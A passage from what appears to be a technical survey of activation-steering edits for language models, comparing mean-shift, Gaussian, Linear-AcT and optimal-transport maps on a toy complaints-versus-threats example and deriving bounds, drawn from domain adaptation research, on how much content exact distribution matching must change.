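- W = Σ_s^(−1/2) (Σ_s^(1/2) Σ_t Σ_s^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ_s^(−1/2),
- b = m_t − Wm_s.

This map moves activations by the smallest average squared distance of any affine map that matches both the mean and the covariance. Singh and colleagues apply it only to activations they classify as belonging to the source.

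*SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) uses the same map to update facts that a model recalls, such as who is president. It records source activations on prompts about the outdated fact, including paraphrases and logical consequences. For the target activations, it puts text before the same prompts so that the unedited model gives the new answer. Each source prompt therefore has a target counterpart, but the formula uses only the means and covariances, not the pairing.

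The theorem of Singh and colleagues requires both matrices to be invertible. In the running example they are not, because tone has no spread in either the source or the target. If we give tone the same small spread in both, W stretches content by a factor of 2.04 and does not stretch tone. This puts complaints at (−1.27, 3) and threats at (6.90, 3), as the coordinate-wise Gaussian map does.

The same difficulty arises with real data. A covariance matrix estimated from n texts has rank at most n − 1, so 700 sentences cannot give an invertible matrix for activations with 2,304 numbers. In their classification experiments, Singh and colleagues first reduced the activations of Llama 2 7B to 768 numbers each.

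The full map can also turn differences in tone into differences in content. Suppose content and tone both have variance 1 in the source and in the target. They are uncorrelated in the source, but in the target their correlation is 0.5, perhaps because thank-you notes are warmer than polite complaints. Coordinate by coordinate, the spreads already match, so the Gaussian map is a plain shift. The full matrix is

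W = [0.97 0.26; 0.26 0.97],

with a semicolon between its rows. A source text whose tone is 1 unit above average gets an extra push of 0.26 along the content axis, merely for being less rude than its neighbors.

The choice between the two kinds of map matters more when content is not aligned with a single activation. Rodríguez and colleagues observe that individual activations in current models mostly have single-peaked distributions, and they leave distributions with several peaks outside the scope of Linear-AcT. Texts may still form separate groups, because the direction that separates them can be spread thinly over many activations.

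Suppose the content direction is spread equally across all 2,304 numbers of a Gemma-2-2B activation. The square root of 2,304 is 48, so complaints and threats that lie 4 units apart differ by 4/48, or about 0.08, in each number. Suppose also that, within each kind of text, every number varies independently with standard deviation 1. The distribution of each number then has a single peak. The coordinate-wise Gaussian map has slopes of about 1.003 and hardly differs from the mean shift, so it moves the average threat to about 4.4 on the content axis.

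Along the combined direction, however, the variance is 4.84 in the source and 17 in the target. The full map stretches content by a factor of 1.87, moving the average threat to 6.5 and the average complaint to −1.0. An edit that ignores correlations may therefore preserve content only because it is too simple to match the target's mixture. How closely real models match this calculation depends on how evenly they spread content over the numbers in each activation.

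### Moving clusters to a balanced plan

Instead of fitting one affine map, an edit can pair groups of activations by balanced transport. The example's plan has one free choice. Let t be the mass that goes from threats to thank-yous, anywhere from 0 to 0.2. The constraints then fix the other three entries:

| | Polite complaints | Thank-yous |
|---|---|---|
| Rude complaints | 0.4 + t | 0.2 − t |
| Threats | 0.4 − t | t |

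The squared distance along the content axis is 4² = 16 from a threat to the polite complaints, 6² = 36 from a threat to the thank-yous, and 10² = 100 from a rude complaint to the thank-yous. If t is the share of all activations that move from threats to thank-yous, the total is 16(0.4 − t) + 36t + 100(0.2 − t) = 26.4 − 80t, plus 9 for the change of tone. This is smallest when t takes its largest possible value, 0.2. Every rude complaint then becomes a polite complaint, half the threats become polite complaints, and the other half become thank-yous.

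Here all the rude complaints go to the polite complaints, but only because of where the thank-yous lie. If the thank-yous were at (−10, 3) instead of (10, 3), they would be nearer to the rude complaints than to the threats. The optimal plan would then send all the threats to the polite complaints and a third of the rude complaints to the thank-yous. A group with a good counterpart can therefore lose it because another group takes its place.

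The plan can send one group to several destinations, so using it as an edit requires a rule for where to move that group. Picking a destination at random would reproduce the target distribution exactly, but the same threat could become a complaint on one run and a thank-you on the next. The usual alternative is the barycentric projection, which sends the group to the average of its destinations. The threats would then move to (5, 3), halfway between (0, 3) and (10, 3), and no target text lies there.

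Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, build their edit, CHaRS, on this average. They note that the average stays close to the optimal map when the destinations vary little. The threats' destinations vary a great deal, with a standard deviation of 5. The standard deviation can be calculated from the plan, so a high value could serve as a warning that a cluster has no single good destination. A low value would not prove that the content matches, because a cluster of threats that goes entirely to polite complaints has no variation in its destinations.

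The theory behind CHaRS treats the source and target as mixtures of Gaussians, with a separate affine map for each pair of clusters. Estimating covariances in high dimensions is noisy and takes a lot of computation, so the practical method assumes that paired clusters have equal covariances. The map for each pair then reduces to a shift from the source cluster's center to the target cluster's center.

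CHaRS also adds the entropy term described earlier, which spreads the plan. The four costs in the example, including tone, are 9, 25, 45 and 109. If the strength of the term equals their median, 35, solving for the plan gives t = 0.16. About 6% of the rude complaints' mass now goes to the thank-yous. The complaints' average destination moves from (0, 3) to (0.64, 3), and the threats' average destination moves from (5, 3) to (4.03, 3), almost exactly where polite threats would lie. Spreading the plan therefore improves the result for the threats, which have no counterpart in the target, and worsens it for the complaints, which have one, although the method isn't designed to do this.

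### Routing an activation to clusters

A new activation need not sit at a cluster's center, so CHaRS mixes the clusters' displacements. Let uᵢ be the center of source cluster i, pᵢ its share of the source, and Dᵢ the displacement from uᵢ to its average destination. The edit is

T(x) = x + α Σᵢ wᵢ(x)Dᵢ, with wᵢ(x) = pᵢk(x, uᵢ) / Σₗ pₗk(x, uₗ),

where α is the strength and k(x, uᵢ) = exp(−‖x − uᵢ‖²/(2h²)) is a weight that falls with distance. The bandwidth h determines how fast it falls.

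In the example, with the optimal transport plan and α = 1, the complaints have displacement (0, 3) and the threats (1, 3). Let k be the weight of the other cluster relative to an activation's own. Along the content axis, a threat then moves by 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6k) and a complaint by 0.4k/(0.6 + 0.4k). If k is near 0, each activation moves by roughly its own cluster's displacement, so complaints go to (0, 3) and threats to (5, 3). If k is 1, distance makes no difference and both groups move by 0.4 along the content axis, as under the mean shift. CHaRS with the optimal transport plan therefore lies between the mean shift and the averaged transport plan.

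Abdullaev and colleagues set the bandwidth h to the median of the squared distances from x to the cluster centers, which makes the edit in this example close to a mean shift. For a threat, those squared distances are 0 and 16, so h = 8 and k = exp(−16/128) = 0.88. The threats move by 0.43 and the complaints by 0.37.

This rule also depends on the units, because it divides a squared distance by the square of a squared distance. If typical squared distances are around 100, the exponents are around 1/200, so the weights are almost equal. According to Makarov, the released code instead divides each squared distance by the median squared distance, which removes the dependence on units.

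The default bandwidth in Makarov's code limits how much such a rule can favor one cluster over another. If two clusters' squared distances from x are both at most the median, their weights differ by a factor of at most e, about 2.7. If the rule favored the threats' own cluster by that factor, the threats would land at 4.64. A bandwidth one tenth as large allows a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, which would put the threats almost exactly at 5.

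In Abdullaev and colleagues' method, the plan must match the cluster sizes on both sides, so once the computation has converged, the row for threats adds up to 0.4 however bad the match is. They suggest that poorly matched clusters send out little mass and so count for less in the routing, but this could happen only if the plan were allowed to leave mass unmoved.

They also propose a reduced version that keeps the average displacement plus the few directions in which the displacements between pairs of clusters differ most. In the example, those displacements differ only in content, so the first direction it would keep is the one along which meaning changes. If it kept none of these directions, it would be the mean shift.

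### Why the displacements average to the mean shift

The mean shift appears at one end of the routing rule because of an identity that Makarov proves for every balanced plan. Let πᵢⱼ be the mass that goes from source cluster i to target cluster j, let vⱼ be the center of target cluster j, and let qⱼ be its share. The identity is

Σᵢ pᵢDᵢ = m_t − m_s.

The proof needs only the definition of the displacement and the plan's constraints:

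1. The average destination of cluster i is (1/pᵢ) Σⱼ πᵢⱼvⱼ, so pᵢDᵢ = Σⱼ πᵢⱼvⱼ − pᵢuᵢ.
2. Adding over i gives Σⱼ (Σᵢ πᵢⱼ)vⱼ − Σᵢ pᵢuᵢ.
3. Each target cluster receives exactly its own mass, so Σᵢ πᵢⱼ = qⱼ, and the first term becomes Σⱼ qⱼvⱼ.
4. The average of the cluster centers, weighted by cluster size, is the mean of the whole set. The two terms are therefore m_t and m_s.

The cost never enters the proof, so the identity holds for bad plans as well as good ones. Three plans for the example confirm it on the content axis, where the mean shift is 0.4:

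| Plan | Displacement of complaints | Displacement of threats | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest plan | 0 | 1 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 |
| Every cluster spread over the whole target | 2 | −2 | 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4 |
| Most expensive plan | 3.33 | −4 | 0.6 × 3.33 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.4 |

In the most expensive plan, all the threats become polite complaints and a third of the rude complaints become thank-yous.

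An edit that changed only tone would have zero content displacement for both clusters. That is impossible here because, by the identity, the weighted average of the two displacements must be 0.4. Whenever the two sets have different average content, every balanced plan must move the content of at least one cluster. The choice of plan only affects which clusters move and how far.

Makarov uses the identity to locate the difference between a clustered edit and the mean shift. At strength 1, the difference at x is

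Σᵢ (wᵢ(x) − pᵢ)Dᵢ.

If the routing weights equal the cluster sizes, the difference is zero and the plan has no effect. For a threat routed entirely to its own cluster, the content part is (0 − 0.6) × 0 + (1 − 0.4) × 1 = 0.6, which is the distance from 4.4 to 5.

The result depends on including the cluster sizes in the routing weights. Without them, a flat kernel weights every cluster equally, so the content push is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 for the optimal plan and (2 − 2)/2 = 0 for the plan that spreads every cluster over the whole target. All texts still receive the same push, but it no longer equals the mean shift.

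### Which edits change content and which leave the target's support

If the target contained 60% polite complaints at (0, 3) and 40% polite threats at (4, 3), nearly all these edits would do the same thing. The mean shift would be (0, 3), the Gaussian and Linear-AcT slopes would be 1, and the cheapest plan would move every text straight up. (CHaRS could still deviate a little through its entropy term.) The disagreements in the actual example come from unmatched mass:

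| Edit | Rude complaints go to | Threats go to | From threats to nearest target text | Average change of content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | (0.4, 3) | (4.4, 3) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Gaussian map | (−1.27, 3) | (6.90, 3) | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Linear-AcT, LinEAS | (0, 3) | (5, 3) | 5 | 0.4 |
| CHaRS, cheapest plan and narrow routing | (0, 3) | (5, 3) | 5 | 0.4 |
| Balanced plan without averaging | (0, 3) | half to (0, 3), half to (10, 3) | 0 | 2.0 |

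Only the balanced plan puts every text inside the target's support, but it also changes content the most, turning each threat into a complaint or a thank-you. The other edits leave the threats in a region with no target texts, though the activation (4.4, 3) may still produce a polite threat if the later layers process content and tone independently.

The point (5, 3) looks nearly as good as (4.4, 3), since it is only 1 unit from where polite threats would lie. But its position depends on the thank-yous, which have nothing to do with threats. For every unit the thank-yous move to the right, the threats move 0.2 under the mean shift, 0.5 under Linear-AcT and averaged transport, and 0.69 under the Gaussian map. If the thank-yous were at (20, 3), the threats would land at 6.4, 10 and 13.8 on the content axis, respectively. The mean shift is the least sensitive because the thank-yous affect it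 only through their 20% share of the target mean.

All these positions assume the edit is applied at full strength. Rodríguez and colleagues let the user choose a strength λ between 0 and 1 and replace T(a) with (1 − λ)a + λT(a). At λ = 0.5, even the balanced plan moves a rude complaint outside the target's support, to (0, 1.5), where neither set has any texts. Strengths above 1 overshoot the target, as in the earlier example of triple strength. Makarov tests the mean shift at strengths up to 6.

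## The least change of meaning that exact matching forces

The balanced plan turned every threat in the running example into a complaint or a thank-you note, and no other exact match could have avoided this. When the source and target contain different mixtures of content, matching their activations exactly forces some texts to change content, and a short calculation gives the smallest share of texts that must change.

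### The bound

Suppose that the later layers treat each activation z as coming from a text with some content r(z). We can then say that the model reads z as r(z). As before, p(c) and q(c) are the shares of source and target texts with content c. The bound needs two assumptions:

- The edited source activations have exactly the same distribution as the target activations.
- The model reads target activations correctly, so it reads a polite complaint as a complaint.

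Under these assumptions, the contents that the model reads from the edited source texts have distribution q, because the same activations give the same readings. The original contents have distribution p. Texts that start with content c make up a share p(c), and texts that the model reads as c after the edit make up a share q(c). A text that keeps content c belongs to both groups, so such texts make up at most the smaller of the two shares. Adding over all kinds of content gives

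share of texts changed ≥ 1 − Σ_c min(p(c), q(c)) = ½ Σ_c |p(c) − q(c)|.

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the two content distributions, TV(p, q). It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no content in common. It also equals the sum of the shortfalls in the target.

| Content | Source share | Target share | Most that can stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
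| Complaints | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Threats | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Thank-yous | 0% | 20% | 0% |

At most 60% of the texts can keep their content, so at least 40% must change. The optimal balanced plan changes exactly 40%, but other balanced plans can change more. If t is again the share of all activations that go from threats to thank-yous, a plan changes the content of a share 0.6 − t of the texts, which is 40% at t = 0.2 and 60% at t = 0. The plan blurred by the entropy term has t = 0.16 and changes 44%.

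By the same argument, if the source has more of content c than the target, at least a fraction 1 − q(c)/p(c) of the source texts with that content must change. For threats, this fraction is 100%. The overall 40% is an average over the source mixture, so it doesn't hold for each kind of content. Under the plan that changes the fewest texts, every threat would change content and no complaint would.

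Dixon and colleagues describe steering as moving one distribution of activations to another while disturbing unrelated reasoning as little as possible. When the two distributions contain different mixtures of content, these aims conflict whichever exact map is used.

### Cats and dogs

The same conflict appears in domain adaptation. Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019) prove a version for two classes in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*. Let ρ_S and ρ_T be the shares of positive examples in the source and target. If a classifier makes no errors on the source, and its features have the same distribution in both domains, then its error on the target is at least |ρ_S − ρ_T|. With two classes, this is the total variation distance between the source and target label distributions.

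Their example has a source with 50% dogs and 50% cats, and a target with 25% dogs and 75% cats. Because the features match, the classifier must label the same proportion of animals as dogs in both domains. It therefore labels half the target animals as dogs when only a quarter are, so its accuracy on the target is at most 75%.

The proof also holds for activation edits, where the source and target exchange roles. Wu and colleagues' classifier is accurate on the source, where it has labels, and makes its errors on the target, whereas an edited language model is accurate on the target, whose activations are ordinary, and makes its errors on the edited source.

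Wu and colleagues also tested the prediction on artificial data. The source had equal numbers from two classes, while the target had 10% from one and 90% from the other, so perfect alignment would limit accuracy to 60%. The domain-adversarial network of Ganin and colleagues averaged 59.1%, close to that limit. A network trained only on the source, without alignment, reached 89.4%. When the target was also balanced, alignment gave more than 99% accuracy, so the difference in class proportions caused the loss.

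A second result shows that the trouble lies in requiring the two densities to be equal. For any pair of class shares, Wu and colleagues construct features that allow perfect classification in both domains, provided that the target density may exceed the source density by a factor of

max{ρ_T/ρ_S, (1 − ρ_T)/(1 − ρ_S)}.

In the example with cats and dogs, the factor is 1.5. The target's dogs are spread thinly over the region of the source's dogs, and its cats are packed densely into the region of the source's cats. The corresponding factor for an edit is the largest value of p(c)/q(c). It would be 8 for threats if polite threats made up 5% of the target, but it is infinite in the running example, where the target has none. Allowing unequal densities can therefore handle content that is rare in the target, but not content that is missing from it. Even when a good solution exists, training may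 instead find one that swaps the classes.

### When the match is imperfect

Real edits rarely match the target exactly, and models sometimes misread ordinary text. Let d be the total variation distance between the edited source activations and the target activations, and let e be the share of target texts that the model misreads. The bound becomes

share of texts changed ≥ TV(p, q) − d − e.

The proof passes from p to q in three steps:

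1. The original source contents and the contents read after the edit differ by at most the share of texts changed.
2. The contents read from the edited source and from the target differ by at most d, because reading activations cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart.
3. The contents read from the target and its true contents differ by at most e.

Total variation obeys the triangle inequality, so TV(p, q) is at most the sum of these three distances.

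*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves the two-class version for a different problem, in which a predictor should give positive predictions to two groups at the same rate. In the paper's census data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned at least $50,000. If a predictor has equal positive rates for men and women, its error rates for the two groups must therefore add up to at least 19.7%. Zhao and Gordon trained networks to hide gender from an adversary. At the strongest setting, the gap between the groups' positive rates fell from 18.9 to 2.8 percentage points, while the sum of the error rates rose from 27.5% to 36.0%.

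Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give a related bound with a different measure of distance. If m = (p + q)/2, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

D(p, q) = ½ Σ_c p(c) log₂(p(c)/m(c)) + ½ Σ_c q(c) log₂(q(c)/m(c)),

and its square root is the Jensen–Shannon distance. Let D_Y be the divergence between the two label distributions and D_Z the divergence between the two feature distributions. When D_Y is at least D_Z, the source and target errors satisfy

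ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½(√D_Y − √D_Z)².

A corollary allows a separate transformation for each domain. This covers an activation edit, which changes the source activations and leaves the target activations alone. Zhao and colleagues conclude that separate transformations do not help if the label shares differ between the domains.

For Wu and colleagues' cats and dogs, D_Y is 0.049. If the features match exactly, the minimum joint error is therefore 2.4% under the Jensen–Shannon bound, compared with 25% under the total variation bound. With an exact match, the total variation bound is always at least twice as large, because the Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds the total variation distance.

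The Jensen–Shannon bound can be stronger when the match is imperfect. Suppose threats make up 10% of the source and none of the target. Suppose also that 44% of the edited activations and 56% of the target activations lie in one half of activation space, and the two distributions are otherwise identical. Then d is 0.12, more than the 0.10 difference in content, so the total variation bound gives no information. The Jensen–Shannon bound still requires a joint error of at least 0.8%, because it gives more weight to a class that is absent from one side than to an equal difference between two common classes.

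| Case | Total variation bound | Jensen–Shannon bound |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs, exact match | 25% | 2.4% |
| Running example, exact match | 40% | 15.5% |
| 10% threats against none, imperfect match | No information | 0.8% |

(The running example has three kinds of content and so needs an extension of the Jensen–Shannon bound to any number of classes, which Tachet des Combes and others proved later.)

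Zhao and colleagues also trained the domain-adversarial network on pairs of digit collections with different shares of each digit. In all four tasks, accuracy on the target rose quickly, peaked in fewer than ten iterations and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the source kept improving. The decline was stronger when they removed 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from the source. Accuracy could decline late in training for other reasons, but the decline grew with the imbalance, which supports their explanation.

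### Equal shares are not enough

If the total variation distance is zero, exact matching does not force any change of content, but changes may still happen, as Zhao and colleagues show with an example on a line. The source points are spread evenly from −1 to 0, and the target points from 1 to 2. A point has label 1 if it lies between −1/2 and 3/2, and label 0 otherwise. Each domain is therefore half 0 and half 1, and the same rule classifies every point in both domains correctly.

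Zhao and colleagues add 1 to every source point and subtract 1 from every target point. Both domains then fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, but with opposite labels. Any classifier that uses the new positions is wrong about exactly one domain at each point, so its error rates on the two domains add up to 1. Their bound is zero here, and they acknowledge that it is not always tight.

The corresponding edit would leave the target in place and move the source onto it. The map that moves points the least is T(x) = x + 2. It sends −0.25 (label 1) to 1.75 (label 0), and −0.75 (label 0) to 1.25 (label 1). Every label flips, even though the distributions match exactly and the class shares are equal. This map is also the mean shift, so the simplest edit fails in the same way.

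One exact map preserves every label by adding 2.5 to source points below −1/2 and 1.5 to those above. Its average squared distance is ½ × 6.25 + ½ × 2.25 = 4.25. The method instead selects a map that gets every label wrong, because that map's average squared distance is 4, the minimum, about 6% lower. In Johansson and colleagues' example of the square, the data did not favor either solution, but here minimizing the distance selects the wrong one.

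Kirchmeyer, Rakotomamonjy and colleagues (2021), in *Mapping conditional distributions for domain adaptation under generalized target shift*, give conditions under which the cheapest map pairs classes correctly. Their setting is close to activation editing, because they keep the network that computes the features fixed and learn a map that moves only the source features. They also estimate the target's class shares and reweight the source to match, so they do not require equal shares. With squared distances, the conditions are:

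- Each source class occupies its own region.
- The cheapest map sends each source class as a whole to a single target class.
- Pairing every class with its own counterpart costs no more in total than any other pairing.
- No target class has a distribution that is a mixture of the other classes' distributions.

The third condition fails in Zhao and colleagues' example, where the correct pairing totals 1.5² + 2.5² = 8.5 and the wrong one totals 2² + 2² = 8. The second condition fails in the running example because the plan with the lowest total splits the threats between two kinds of text. The third condition holds if each class is nearer to its own counterpart than to any other target class. This seems plausible for a small change of tone, but checking it requires target texts with content labels.

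### When matching is safe

*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proposes matching each class separately. Features satisfy generalized label shift if each class's features have the same distribution in both domains, though the proportions of the classes may differ.

This means edited rude complaints look like polite complaints, and edited threats look like polite threats. The model then reads each kind of edited text as accurately as the same kind of target text. If it misreads at most 2% of each kind in the target, it misreads at most 2% of the edited source, whatever the mix of kinds. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for classifiers, that the source and target errors add up to at most twice the source error on the worst class.

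When the shares differ, an edit that satisfies this condition usually cannot match the overall target distribution. *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (Luo and Ren, 2024) proves that no transformation can match both the individual classes and the overall distribution, provided that no class's distribution is a combination of the others'. The overall distribution is the sum of the class distributions weighted by their shares, so if class A makes up 60% of one domain and 40% of the other, matching the classes leaves the overall distributions different.

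The remedy is to reweight one side before matching. For an edit, each target text with content c would get weight p(c)/q(c), where p(c) and q(c) are the shares of that content in the source and target, so that the weighted target had the source's mixture. If polite threats made up 5% of the target, each would count eight times. In the running example, polite complaints would get weight 0.75 and thank-yous weight 0, but threats would need a weight of 0.4/0, which is undefined. Tachet des Combes and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every class occurs on the side that gets the weights.

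Reweighting alone does not prevent exchanges like the one in Zhao and colleagues' example, where every weight is already 1. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that a reweighted match is sufficient if we can also divide the feature space into one region per class, so that each class stays inside its own region in both domains. No such division exists in Zhao and colleagues' example, because the map x + 2 puts source points with label 1 where the target points have label 0.

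If generalized label shift holds, the weights can be estimated with labels from only the source. In the example with cats and dogs, suppose a classifier labels 90% of each class correctly. It then labels 0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 75% = 30% of the target animals as dogs. We know its error rates from the source, so we can work back from that 30% to the true shares of 25% dogs and 75% cats. The source weights are then 0.5 for dogs and 1.5 for cats.

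Tachet des Combes and colleagues tested reweighting on handwritten digits. They kept only 30% of the source examples from half the classes and compared the results with those on the original data:

| Method | Accuracy, original source | Accuracy, unbalanced source |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Plain alignment | 93.2% | 83.2% |
| Alignment with the true weights | 95.3% | 94.5% |

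The imbalance lowered plain alignment's accuracy by about ten points and reweighted alignment's by less than one. Plain alignment again became less accurate as training continued, while the reweighted version kept improving, which supports Zhao and colleagues' explanation of the decline. Alignment with estimated weights beat plain alignment on all 100 further tasks with different mixtures of digits. Plain alignment still did better than no adaptation on the unbalanced digits, so unequal shares do not always cancel its benefits.

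### From classifiers to activation edits

The bound applies most directly to edits whose objective is an exact match, such as the balanced transport used by Khayatan and colleagues. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) describes steering as a gradual path that starts at the distribution of undesired activations and must end at the distribution of desired ones. But the finished method leaves some activations unedited, so its output need not match the target.

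The bound gives no information about the mean shift in the running example. None of the edited activations coincides with a target activation, so d is 1 and the bound is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. This agrees with the earlier finding that the mean shift leaves threats close to where polite threats would lie. Under Linear-AcT, only the edited threats don't coincide with target activations, so d is 0.4 and the bound is zero.

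However, the mean shift is not always exempt. As Makarov points out, it is the optimal map between two Gaussian distributions with equal covariances, and in that case it matches the target exactly. Suppose that the model treats values above 0 on a content axis as threats and values below 0 as complaints. The source values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so half are threats. The target values have the same spread but mean 0.67, so 75% are threats. Adding 0.67 to every source value turns the 25% of source texts between −0.67 and 0 from complaints into threats, which is the minimum that the bound allows.

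Measuring d on real activations is difficult because two finite samples with no point in common always have a total variation distance of 1, even if they come from the same distribution. Zhao and Gordon give a version of their bound that uses the difference between predictions instead of the difference between features. For an edit, we can similarly label the content of the edited model's outputs and compare their mixture with that of the source texts. If 40% of the source texts are threats but only 10% of the outputs are, at least 30% of the texts have changed content. Texts may have changed content even if the mixture is the same, because the changes can cancel out.

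Many edits match less than the full distribution that later layers receive. For example, Linear-AcT leaves the earlier source points (0, 1) and (1, 0) unchanged, although the target points are (0, 0) and (1, 1). If content is whether the two numbers agree, the source and target have no content in common. Similarly, an edit may match the distribution of single-token activations while later layers compute a text's content from all its tokens together. The bound covers such edits only if the match extends to everything the later layers use.

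Unlike a classifier's labels, categories of content are not fixed, so the minimum change depends on how finely we divide the content. If complaints and threats both count as grievances, the source is 100% grievances and the target 80%, so the minimum change is 20%. If complaints and threats are separate, it is 40%. Suppose the rude complaints are half about refunds and half about deliveries, while refund complaints make up 10% of the target and delivery complaints 70%. Dividing complaints by topic then raises the minimum to 60%, because there are too few polite refund complaints. If each text were its own category, the minimum would be 100% for two sets with no text in common. Each figure is correct for its own division of content, so the user has to decide which distinctions the edit should preserve.

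No list is needed if the distance between contents is defined. The average change of content is then at least the smallest average distance, unsquared, that any plan can achieve in moving the source contents to the target contents. On the running example's content axis, the plan that achieves this moves 20% of the texts by 4 and another 20% by 6, so the minimum is 0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.0. An edit that matches only the means must change content by at least the difference between them, which is 0.4. The balanced plan and the mean shift attain these minimums, respectively. If the model reads content directly from this axis, matching the whole distribution therefore changes content five times as much as matching the mean.

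## What domain adaptation and image translation found

Image researchers encountered the conflict between matching distributions and preserving content before anyone fitted activation edits to distributions. The conflict is easy to observe in images because misclassified images lower a classifier's accuracy, and a tumor that translation adds to a brain scan is visible.

### Negative transfer

Domain adaptation is meant to make a classifier more accurate on the target, but sometimes it makes the classifier less accurate. In *Partial Adversarial Domain Adaptation*, Cao, Ma and colleagues (2018) describe negative transfer as an adapted classifier performing worse on the target than one trained only on the source. For a fair comparison, both classifiers need the same architecture, starting weights and labeled data, and the difference should exceed the variation between training runs.

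Negative transfer means that adaptation does worse than no adaptation, so a smaller gain does not count. In the earlier experiment with handwritten digits, the imbalance reduced the gain from alignment but did not cause negative transfer. In Wu and colleagues' artificial data, alignment caused negative transfer of about 30 points.

### Extra classes in the source

In partial domain adaptation, the source has classes that the target lacks. In Cao and colleagues' example, the source contains televisions, chairs and mugs, while the target contains only chairs and mugs. This is common because people want to reuse large labeled collections, such as ImageNet with its 1,000 classes, for small unlabeled ones. Since the target has no labels, nobody knows in advance which source classes to delete.

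Suppose each of the three classes makes up a third of the source, and the target is half chairs and half mugs. If domain-adversarial training fully succeeds, the televisions cause errors as follows:

1. The classifier must recognize the source televisions, so their features occupy a region of their own, which holds a third of the source mass.
2. The features must have the same distribution in both domains, so this region must also hold a third of the target mass.
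3. The target has no televisions, so chairs and mugs have to fill the region.
4. The classifier labels everything in the region as a television.

The misclassified chairs and mugs all have counterparts in the source. They are matched to the source's televisions instead, because the target has no televisions and something in it must be matched to them.

The running example contains this problem and its reverse. Source and target swap roles in an edit, so the thank-you notes correspond to the televisions. Edited texts must fill the thank-you notes' 20% of the target, although no source text is a thank-you note. The threats correspond to target images whose class is missing from the source, a setting called open set domain adaptation. The classifier has no correct class for these images, however well it aligns the others. Tang and Jia (2020), in *Discriminative Adversarial Domain Adaptation*,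 consider false alignment inevitable in both settings and propose a separate remedy for each.

Cao and colleagues looked for the mechanism in DANN, the domain-adversarial network of Ganin and colleagues. They trained it on Amazon product pictures from 31 classes and adapted it to webcam photographs of 10 of those classes. When they plotted its features, the target images lay among all the source classes, including those absent from the target. The network's average prediction for the target images also gave substantial weight to absent classes. They also report that DANN's error on the target rose during training, but this is weaker evidence because the error rose in the network without adaptation too, which alignment cannot explain.

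### How large the losses are

The measured losses range from negligible to very large. *Bi-level Unbalanced Optimal Transport for Partial Domain Adaptation* (Chen, Ren and Yan, 2025) compares methods on ImageCLEF, a benchmark of three photograph collections with the same 12 classes and 50 images per class. Each of the six tasks uses one collection as the source and six classes of another as the target. A network trained only on the source averages 84.1%, while DANN averages 83.7% and is less accurate on five of the six tasks. This meets the definition of negative transfer, but each target set has only 300 images, so the average loss is about one image per task.

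Tang and Jia list much larger losses, most of them taken from Cao and colleagues' 2018 experiments. *Learning to Transfer Examples for Partial Domain Adaptation* (Cao, You and colleagues, 2019), which shares three authors with the 2018 work, reports new results on three of the benchmarks. Both sets of results in the table use ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network pretrained on ImageNet.

| Benchmark | Source classes | Target classes | 2018: no adaptation | 2018: DANN | 2019: no adaptation | 2019: DANN |
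|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | 31 | 10 | 75.6% | 42.4% | 87.1% | 86.5% |
| Office-Home | 65 | 25 | 53.7% | 47.4% | 61.4% | 61.7% |
| ImageNet and Caltech-256 | 1,000 or 256 | 84 | 68.9% | 60.8% | 70.5% | 69.2% |
| VisDA, synthetic to real | 12 | 6 | 45.3% | 51.0% | – | – |

In an Office-31 experiment reported in 2018, a network trained on webcam photographs correctly classified 94.3% of the pictures from a better camera without any adaptation. Adapting it with DANN lowered this to 38.9%. The cause seems to be that the target lacked some of the source classes, because DANN slightly raised accuracy, from 81.9% to 82.5%, in Tang and Jia's comparison with all 31 classes on both sides.

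In the 2019 results, however, DANN no longer causes a loss on the camera task, where it raises accuracy from 98.1% to 98.7%. The average loss on Office-31 shrinks to half a point, which is less than the reported variation between runs. The two papers describe very similar training procedures, so the reason for the difference is unclear. The 2019 results still include large losses with other networks or methods. With VGG, an older image network, DANN lowers the Office-31 average from 81.0% to 68.7%. With ResNet-50, a method called DAN, which reduces the maximum mean discrepancy between the domains, lowers it from 87.1% to 71.3%.

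One possible explanation is that the networks matched the distributions to different degrees, since a loose match does little damage. If all the classes in Office-31 were equally common, the bound from the previous section would limit a perfectly aligned network to 10/31, or about 32%. The 2018 result of 42.4% is not far above this limit, but the 2019 result of 86.5% is. On ImageCLEF, where the classes are equally common, the limit is 50%, so DANN, at 83.7%, must have matched the distributions only loosely, unless it also misclassified many source images.

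In 2018, Cao and colleagues proposed that adversarial methods suffer more than DAN because they match distributions better. This fits their Office-31 results, where DANN reaches 42.4% and DAN 55.4%, but results from 2019 reverse the order. We can therefore infer little from a method's name about how tightly a particular network aligned the domains.

The VisDA result shows that alignment can help even when half the source classes are absent from the target. The source images are computer renderings and the target images are photographs. Without adaptation, the network classifies fewer than half of the photographs correctly, so better recognition of the shared classes can outweigh the errors caused by the absent ones.

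Varying the number of classes shows roughly how the damage grows. In the 2019 experiments on the Amazon and webcam pictures, DANN's accuracy fell quickly once the target had fewer than 23 of the 31 classes. Tang and Jia found no clear decline in a similar test and suggest that a target with fewer classes is also an easier task. When they kept the target at 10 classes and raised the number of source classes from 12 to 31, DANN's accuracy declined, though not steadily. Extra source classes also give any classifier more wrong answers to choose from, so alignment may not explain the whole decline.

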